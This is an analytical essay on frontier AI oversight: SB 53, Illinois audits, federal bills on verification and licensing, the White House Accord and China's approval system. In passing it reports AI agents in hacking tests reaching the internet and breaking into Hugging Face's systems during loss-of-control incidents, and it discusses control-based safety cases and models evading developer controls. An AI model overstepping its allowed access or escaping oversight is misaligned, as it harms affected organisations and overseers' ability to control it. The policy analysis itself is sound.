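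Newsom had already moved to revise the rules. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an executive order of 18 September that gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes, including broader incident reporting. Two days after that deadline, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

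Outsiders can say little about the quality of the incident reports that developers have filed. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The summary may also be hard to interpret, since a low count could mean that little went wrong, that the definition of an incident excluded some of what went wrong, or that developers failed to report.

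In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues treat implementation as a way to gather evidence. In their view, regulating too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies disclose what they know and giving officials ways to check it. They say California's choices as it starts to apply the law include how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They also conclude that the state needs to make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

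This group is sympathetic and has close ties to the people involved. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic. Their view that incident reporting needs work therefore carries some weight, but a list of decisions for regulators doesn't measure how good the published frameworks are.

In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) gave a harsher assessment, scoring the statute against ten governance principles on a four-level scale and finding only partial or vague alignment. The law had been in effect for less than two weeks, so the scores reflect its wording, not developers' conduct.

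### Can a developer comply with a weak framework?

Critics mainly object that SB 53 lets each developer write its own standard. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every model for help with biological weapons, and that it won't release a model that fails. Another promises only to "consider appropriate testing". The first company breaks the law if it skips a single test, while the second can do very little and still comply. To reduce its legal risk, the first company might well promise less the next year.

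The law's defenders reply that publication itself puts pressure on companies. Journalists, customers and rival companies can read a vague framework, and a legislator can cite it as a reason for stricter rules. The attorney general can punish a company that describes tests it never ran, because it has made a false statement. Reason Foundation adds that the field still lacks agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so a legislature that wrote detailed ones now would partly be guessing. On this view, the frameworks provide information that can be used to write better standards.

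The rule on false statements is useful only against dishonesty. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and a framework that is openly weak contains nothing false. In all three US states, the penalties for false statements and unreported incidents also apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but those provisions set no fine for failing to do so.

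Public pressure works only if people can tell whether a company has kept its word. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will rest on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also gives developers 30 days to publish a revised framework, so a company could drop a commitment, release a model and explain the change three weeks later.

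Illinois's annual audits will help show whether developers keep their promises. They won't show whether those promises are adequate, because the auditor checks compliance with the law, and the law accepts the developer's own framework. ARI (2026) therefore proposes that the federal government require each framework to meet minimum standards. This would address the problem directly, though someone would have to write the standards and keep them up to date. The European code goes part of the way, since its signatories must judge risks against stated criteria and a regulator can challenge the result.

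SB 53 gives officials a better basis for catching a company that lies about its precautions than for dealing with one that openly takes few.

### Federal law and the US states

Congress can override US state law with either a federal floor, which sets minimum duties and lets states add more, or a ceiling, which replaces state rules and bars new ones. Developers generally prefer a single national rule because they release the same model everywhere, so the legislature in California or New York can in effect set terms for the whole country. They also want to avoid filing separate reports on the same incident.

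That burden is still modest. Because the laws share so much wording, a company can build one process around the shortest deadline and send the results to several offices. All three state laws also provide for a federal system. California may accept federal incident reporting that is at least as strict as its own. New York may do the same but requires copies of the reports, and Illinois will accept only a federal regime that includes independent audits.

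The White House has tried to limit state laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order in late 2025 relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. New York enacted the RAISE Act anyway, and Illinois followed. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker told reporters that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been "unwilling", the Daily Herald reported.

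The moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have restrained US states without creating any federal safety duties. The main frontier bills of 2026 would create a federal regulator with its own powers, so the debate has shifted towards what states would get for giving up their laws. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* envisages action at several levels of government and institutions that can update standards as the technology changes. ARI objects that adopting SB 53 nationally would give states too little in return, because it would spread a law that has no verification across the country.

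If Congress enacted the shared definition of a critical safety incident and barred states from going further, developers anywhere in the country would not have to report stolen model weights to safety regulators until someone was hurt. California took about two months after the Hugging Face disclosure to order a review of its reporting rules, though Moses notes that the state's new laws usually take effect only the following January. If the federal definition were instead a minimum, states could still make such corrections, but developers would not get the single set of rules they want.

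## Outside audits and evaluators inside companies

Developers write all of these reports about themselves. When a developer tells a regulator that it tested a model for help with biological weapons and found little cause for concern, the regulator usually can't repeat the test or see what the developer left out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that publishing more would solve this. Some of what matters, such as how a company guards its weights, should stay secret, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Outsiders examine some models more closely today, but mostly under private contracts that give the developer a lot of influence over the timing, the scope and what the outsiders may publish.

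Lawmakers have adopted or proposed three kinds of checks. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would have a licensed private body assess the largest developers year-round. California's AB 1 would place evaluators inside the companies.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that later crosses the revenue threshold gets 90 days to comply. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs no licence but must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting people who know about frontier model safety, so an accounting firm might qualify by hiring a few engineers.

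The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act. That section covers the safety framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported them all. The statute's wording is narrower than the description in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which says the audit covers the developer's obligations under the act generally. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls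 in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who ask for the report may still get a redacted version.

An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty of its own, and the developer does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But the attorney general can use the report as a lead and sue over the breach it describes. Levi and colleagues give the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that skips the audit faces the same penalties. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so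 some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

### Continuing assessment under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of large frontier developers. The very large ones would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue the licences and have 180 days to write the rules for them.

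The organisation could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, without waiting for an annual visit. It could subcontract specialised work, such as testing a model's knowledge of toxic chemicals, but would remain responsible for the result.

The organisation would have to answer a much harder question than the Illinois auditor. According to the July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards are acceptable if they reduce the model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweigh that risk.

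If the organisation determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of doing so. An organisation that has serious doubts on 1 March and takes two weeks to confirm them would therefore have until 18 March. After the referral, the Secretary may issue an emergency order.

There is no such route for a less urgent finding, such as that a company's safeguards fall well short of acceptable but nothing terrible is about to happen. According to the summary, the developer must retain the organisation and give it access, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The summary describes no automatic consequence for an unfavourable opinion. The company would presumably dispute the opinion and might later hire another organisation.

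The July version would also stop US states from imposing new auditing or verification duties. That clause targets laws like Illinois's, and it would probably also rule out AB 1's evaluators. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said in September that it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, though it called California's latest laws a step in the right direction.

### Evaluators inside the company

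Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to large frontier developers, so a company could not choose a lenient one. Washenko describes them as third-party auditors placed inside the companies. Mowshowitz considers the evaluators and real enforcement to be among the bill's main additions to SB 53, and expects the bill to pass in similar form. California's attorney general is a co-sponsor of the bill.

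The evaluators could check whether developers follow the bill's other rules. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would also have to report loss-of-control incidents like those of mid-2026 within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says the Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. A company would find it much harder to keep quiet about an incident if a state-assigned evaluator had watched it happen.

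The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in are a useful test of all three inspectors. When an agent reached the internet in late May, a yearly auditor would probably not have read about it until months later, if anyone had recorded it. A verification organisation could have demanded the records that week, but it would have needed a reason to ask. An evaluator working inside the company had the best chance of hearing about it in time, but that chance was modest, because OpenAI's own engineers had the evidence and missed its significance.

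The evaluator might have done better to ask a more routine question, such as whether OpenAI's monitoring software was switched on for the hacking tests. An outsider going through a checklist could have found out on the first day that it was not.

Evaluators who spend a year in the same office may start to see things as the company does. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each of its resident inspectors stays at one power plant. California could do the same, though evaluators who move would lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes them useful.

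Some people who might do the work support the idea. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. That month, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies and what should count as an adequate audit. Mowshowitz says AB 1 follows the recommendations in the group's resulting report and in some places goes further.

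### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, although the White House's December statement lists SpaceX for Musk. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document has two pages, including one for signatures, and Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social.

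Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models don't hack into systems they were not meant to reach.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
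3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

None of this is legally required. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

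The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials and the six companies met and agreed on some. The official notice is a statement on the White House's Rapid Response 47 account on X, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The main commitment is that each company would have its own safety monitoring team and an outside auditor under contract by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

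| What each company agreed to do | By |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

The order is a little odd, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor would check. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It would choose and pay the auditor, whose findings would go to its own board.

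One advantage of the accord over Illinois's law is that its auditors should start a year earlier. The accord may also have some indirect legal force, because a large developer that falsely claimed to have these controls could break SB 53's rule against misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Following the framework and being safe enough

An audit can confirm that a company kept every promise in its framework without showing that its model is safe. Suppose the framework forbids release if the model helps untrained people in a trial to complete more than a fifth of the steps needed to grow a dangerous virus. An auditor can check from the records that the trial took place, that the result was below a fifth and that the right executive approved the release. Financial auditors do similar work, and a competent firm could learn to do this.

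To judge whether the model is safe enough, an inspector has to ask why the limit is a fifth. The people in the trial may have given up too soon, or the model might have done better with other software. The inspector must also estimate whether the safeguards will withstand people who spend months trying to get around them.

The FRONTIER Act's definition gives the inspector a standard, but it is hard to apply. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits in a year, and the only catastrophe worth considering would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by its cost:

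1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

3% × $1 trillion = $30 billion

The benefits outweigh the risk and the safeguards are acceptable if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, but not if it is 3%. Judging the safeguards therefore requires distinguishing a 1% chance from a 3% chance of something that has never happened, and nobody has a test that can do that. The definition also treats the benefits and losses as if they fell on the same people, but the developer and its customers would get much of the $20 billion, while the victims of a catastrophe might never have used the model.

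The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in an older post that the science was too immature for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. It saw them as a snapshot of what a model can do and where it is vulnerable, and as an incentive for companies to do better.

Brundage and colleagues came to a compatible view in January 2026. They rank audits on four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to private information, makes them less reliant on what the company tells them and covers the company as a whole. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out important deception by the company, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes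 the model or the software around it. They would attach conditions to each finding so that it lapses when the conditions no longer hold, whereas an annual report to the Illinois attorney general does not lapse in this way.

California has started to work on the missing standards. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, sets standards for independent verification organisations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. When the bill was before the legislature, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described a commission of industry experts, academics and officials that would write AI safety standards. The standards would be voluntary, but they would give inspectors something to measure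 against other than the company's own framework. One interviewee told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations.

Inspectors can be useful before anyone settles these questions. They can conclude that a company has inadequate safeguards if it runs hacking tests with its monitoring switched off, even without knowing the exact probability of harm.

### Paying the inspector

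An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Illinois bars a developer from paying an auditor more for a good result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The problem could be worse for verification organisations. Few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so an organisation might have only two or three possible clients and be unable to survive losing one.

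Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate models or might sell audits, which gives them a reason to favour a new auditing industry, although most of these remedies would place burdens on auditors.

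A milder measure in the FRONTIER Act would have the Comptroller General report to Congress each year on whether verification organisations remain independent of the AI industry. The reports would help Congress notice a problem but would not stop a developer from replacing a strict inspector.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests another option, in which developers pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding payment, though the industry as a whole still could if the association controlled the fund.

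AB 1 deals with the problem most directly by letting the state assign the evaluators. An evaluator the company can't dismiss has much less reason to please it, even if the company ends up paying.

### Finding enough people

Most people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them work for the companies that build them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) acknowledges this and argues that it is a reason to pass the FRONTIER Act. It predicts that engineers and security researchers will move into verification once the law guarantees customers for it, and that insurers may follow.

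That seems plausible over several years, but the deadlines are shorter. The accord gives six companies until the end of December to hire auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would allow six months for the licensing rules. If demand grows faster than the supply of competent auditors, weak firms will get work, and a poor audit may be worse than none because it reassures people. Strict independence rules also reduce the number of eligible auditors. For example, making former OpenAI researchers wait two years before inspecting OpenAI would exclude some of the people who know best where to look.

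Singer and colleagues also think California needs a stronger evaluation ecosystem. A state could start by inspecting the few companies that matter most, and auditors can share specialists through subcontracts. Compliance audits depend less on scarce skills than judgements about safety do, which is a decent reason to do them first.

Governments could also do the testing themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models, and the proposed SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. Government testers don't depend on the companies they test for business, and some can use classified information about weapons that a private auditor could not see. But governments have to recruit from the same small group of experts, usually for less money.

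Government inspectors may not be neutral, because governments buy models from the companies they would inspect and sometimes quarrel with them. Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to admit inspectors from the Commerce Department, which forced it to withdraw two models in June 2026. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. A mixture of public and private inspectors would probably come closer to that than either alone.

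### Keeping secrets

Every inspector who can see a company's weights or training methods is another person a spy might bribe or hack. Developers are right to worry about this, since a stolen copy of a model can do all the damage that the inspection was meant to prevent. Illinois addresses this by letting developers keep the documents on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. They note that companies already open their files to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled conditions.

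Such precautions can weaken the inspection. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes, or to ask a colleague about it. Auditors also need to know what they may pass on. A 2025 version of AB 1405, the California bill that created a register of evaluators, would have let auditors disclose a client's information in response to a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. They could also have shared it with another registered auditor when they needed professional advice.

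*Position* (2025), a paper on outside testing of AI systems, argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation unless the evaluators have privacy from the developer. A company that can read the test questions could train its next model to answer them. This risk would be especially high if evaluators working in the company's offices had to run their tests on its computers, so AB 1's evaluators would need equipment and storage that the company can't inspect.

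## Licensing: approval before training or release

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's approval before selling its model. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer with a bad audit will be able to keep selling its model while the attorney general decides whether to sue. The difference matters most when the evidence about a model is inconclusive, as it often is. A government that can only block models must show that a model is dangerous, so a model of uncertain safety is usually released. A licensing regulator can refuse approval because the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe enough.

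### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, argued that government needs safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing, and a way to make them comply. A regulator could punish breaches afterwards, or developers could need a licence before they release a model widely. The paper favoured a licence on the grounds that punishment comes after the harm. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks already need permission before they start operating. A licence for release alone might still come too late, because thieves can copy an unreleased model, so the paper also raised the possibility of licensing development.

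Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing suited only the riskiest activities, and that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified. That concern is weaker now that models have broken into real companies during testing.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a licensing design for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and the regulator would base its decisions on experiments that demonstrate safety. Scrutiny would continue after release. Salvador also lists five difficulties. Developers might deploy without permission, and the regulator would have to specify what makes a model ready, find experiments it can rely on, let plainly safe models skip the process, and keep the overhead small.

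Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill addressed approval before release. It would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and made participation mandatory above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". It is the only one of the three federal bills that would require a full licence, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write into law the Trump administration's current practice of approving releases.

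Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Under the draft, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

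| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | House discussion draft | Revised House bill |
| Release of a model | Forbidden until approved | Government can block it | Government can block it |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators | Independent verification organisations |
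| Stronger laws in US states | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The last row is a reversal, because as recently as September the draft Stan described would have overridden state AI laws, as would parts of the July FRONTIER Act.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, even without a licence. That seems right, since approval at release would have done little about the break-ins of mid-2026. But a power to block works only if someone uses it. If the evaluators are late or the Secretary hesitates, a developer whose model meets the standards is better off under the SAFE AI Act than under the MONITOR Act.

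None of these arrangements goes as far as Salvador's requirement for approval before training. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, though by different means. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast models' abilities grow or the inputs used to develop them.

The sponsors describe the bill in more modest terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, the only Republican sponsoring any of the three bills, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use. Jacobs calls the emergency authority "targeted" and limits it to serious and immediate danger. Beyer was still asking experts for changes to the text.

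The draft's main weakness is its timing. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law, and developers might have released several generations of models by then.

Outside Congress, binding standards have fairly broad support. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI and groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked that government, rather than companies, set enforceable standards (ARI 2026). They also wanted more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They did not explicitly ask for licensing, and the SAFE AI Act would meet most of their requests without it.

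### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and wants to sell access to it in a country that requires a license for release.

The application should describe the planned product as well as the model's weights, including who will get access, with what tools and under what safeguards. The same model carries different risks depending on whether the developer publishes the weights or runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off customers.

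In many dangerous industries, a company submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments for AI into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. A developer whose model is good at hacking can't argue that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, so it would have to show that its controls work. That is harder than finding a dangerous ability, which a single test can reveal, because no number of tests covers everything an attacker might try.

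The regulator should then repeat some of the developer's tests and add others that the developer hasn't seen. It needs to test the product as customers will get it, since a model that refuses a request in a plain chat window may comply when running as an agent with a long list of tasks.

Then someone has to decide, and the law has to supply a standard. One option is a fixed limit on risk, which runs into the trouble described earlier of telling a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 3% chance. Another is to ask whether the model adds much to the danger from models already on sale. That is easier to judge, but small increases add up. If each model may be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth model after the first is about 2.6 times as risky:

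1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

A procedural standard, under which the developer must run certain tests and get certain scores, gives everyone the most certainty. It also ages fastest.

Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than how a law words its risk threshold. Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill in 2026 under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A licensing law could use the same threshold and produce the opposite result in a doubtful case, because the developer would have to show that no such risk existed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety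 first' approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies".

An approval will usually have conditions. The regulator might let the developer sell the hacking model only to vetted security firms for the first three months, require it to keep records of use, or forbid it from publishing the weights. Conditions let the regulator approve a model that nobody fully understands, which is probably true of most models.

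Changes to a model are hard to license because developers alter their models and the software around them all the time. Requiring approval for every alteration would overwhelm the regulator, but if no alteration needed approval, a developer could get a mild version approved and then retrain it. According to the July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the computation used in any "subsequent substantial modification" counts towards the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but a licence based on that test would miss changes that need little computation, such as removing safeguards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a better method for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan of future changes and how it will test them, and once the FDA accepts the plan, changes within it need no new application.

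A licence should also expire, because users find new ways around safeguards and better tools can bring out abilities that nobody saw when the model was new. Yearly renewal makes the developer test the model again with current methods. Between renewals, the regulator needs the power to withdraw the licence. Withdrawal works well when the model runs on the developer's servers, but it can't recall copies of a model whose weights have been released, so the regulator has good reason to ask for stronger evidence before approving an open-weight release.

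### Companies, training runs and internal use

Lawmakers can attach the licence to different things, and each choice gives the regulator different evidence to work with.

| What needs a licence | What the regulator can examine | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Security, staff, monitoring and past conduct | Reveals little about any one model |
| A training run | Plans, forecasts and results from earlier models | Nobody can test the model yet |
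| Internal use | Tests on the trained or partly trained model | Officials must define "use" and see inside the company |
| Release | Tests on the finished product with its safeguards | Theft or escape may already have happened |

Before a training run, the regulator is really judging whether the developer is ready for what it might get. It can check that the weights will be secure and that someone will test the model along the way. It can also look at how well earlier forecasts turned out. What it can't do is measure the dangerous ability that is the reason for the law. Refusing a run on a forecast is a strong step to take on weak evidence, and waiting is expensive. Suppose a developer has reserved 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each:

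100,000 × $2 × 24 hours = $4.8 million a day

A 60-day wait would cost the developer $288 million if its chips stood idle. The developer would find other work for them, so it would lose less, but it would still apply early and press hard for an answer.

The danger may be growing fastest in companies' internal use of their models. The policy framework annotated in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports early signs of AI speeding up its own development. A company that uses an unreleased model to write its research code gives that model access to some of its most sensitive systems, and a licence required only for release comes too late to affect that access.

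A regulator would need test results before licensing a model for internal use, but testing is itself an internal use. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems were taking a hacking test of the kind a regulator would ask for. Permission would therefore have to come in stages, with each stage supplying the evidence for the next. A developer could first run the model in strict isolation with monitoring, then with a small group of staff, and then more widely.

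A company licence suits conditions that don't change from model to model, such as who can copy the weights and whether staff read security alerts. Bank regulators similarly authorise a bank and supervise it continuously, without approving each loan. For frontier developers, a company licence combined with approval of major releases would cover more than either alone. But a regulator could then threaten the whole company over a dispute about one model.

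### China's approval system

China has had an approval system since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a group that includes most public chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

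In practice, filing works more like approval than registration, because a provider waits for a filing number before it launches. The provider tests its own model and sends the regulator's provincial office the results, information about its training data and a set of test questions. Officials then try the model themselves and pass the application to the national office. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. A company that only connects its product to a model that has already passed can use a simpler local procedure.

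The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from a Chinese standards committee, sets unusually specific tests. The provider must inspect at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. It must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90% acceptably. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

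So a state can run approvals for hundreds of services, with numerical standards and a simple route for small firms, and still have a large AI industry. This is useful evidence that approval is workable. It is much weaker evidence that approval prevents catastrophes, because the Chinese tests deal mainly with what a chatbot tells the public, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Sampling works for these problems because a regulator may reasonably accept one objectionable answer in ten. A model that gave useful help with one in ten requests for a biological weapon would be a disaster, because attackers would repeat the request until it helped.

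The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. They would therefore not cover a break-in by a model in internal testing, like those of mid-2026, although other Chinese laws on hacking and data security would still apply.

Chinese scholars have proposed ways to fill some of these gaps. In March 2024 a group that included Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a scholars' draft of a general AI law. It would create a category of "critical AI", including foundation models above certain levels of computing power, parameters or use, and give their developers heavier duties such as regular risk assessments. A separate model law, written by a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is closer to licensing in the strict sense. It would require a permit to develop or provide anything on a government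 "negative list", and only registration for everything else. Unlike the present system, it could require approval for development as well as public launch, and could cover dangers other than bad content. Both are academic proposals without legal force.

### When the regulator misses its deadline

A law that gives the regulator 60 days to decide also has to specify whether a missed deadline counts as approval, so the developer may release the model, or as refusal, so the developer has to wait.

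Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, was not satisfied with the evidence and kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Congress changed the default in 1962, and since then a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug.

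Suppose an AI regulator receives 18 applications a year and has enough staff to finish reviewing 12. If an unanswered application counts as refused, six are left over at the end of the first year, and a new applicant waits six months before anyone opens its file. The wait grows by another six months each year. The delay harms developers and their customers, including hospitals or researchers who would have used the models. If an unanswered application is approved after 60 days, no one waits longer than that. But once the queue reaches 60 days, about six models a year, a third of the total, are released without a finished review, and the public bears the risk.

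The regulator could limit the damage by reviewing the most worrying models first. But it would have to identify them from the license applications alone, and they may also take the longest to review.

If the regulator's silence counts as approval, a developer gains from answering questions late or sending more documents than the reviewer can read. Stopping the clock while the regulator waits for information deals with this, but it also lets officials delay a decision indefinitely by asking more questions, which is roughly what Kelsey did for good reasons. If silence counts as refusal, officials have little reason to hurry, because they will be blamed for a disaster they approved but not much for a delay.

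The default also matters if a government loses interest in the law. If an application is approved when the regulator doesn't respond, the government can make licensing ineffective by cutting the regulator's staff, without asking the legislature to repeal anything. The same cuts would stop the industry if the default were refusal, so developers would lobby for the regulator to have enough money. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992 in return for targets on speed, and reviews became considerably faster. Fees do make the regulator somewhat dependent on the companies it judges, which is a milder version of the problem with auditors.

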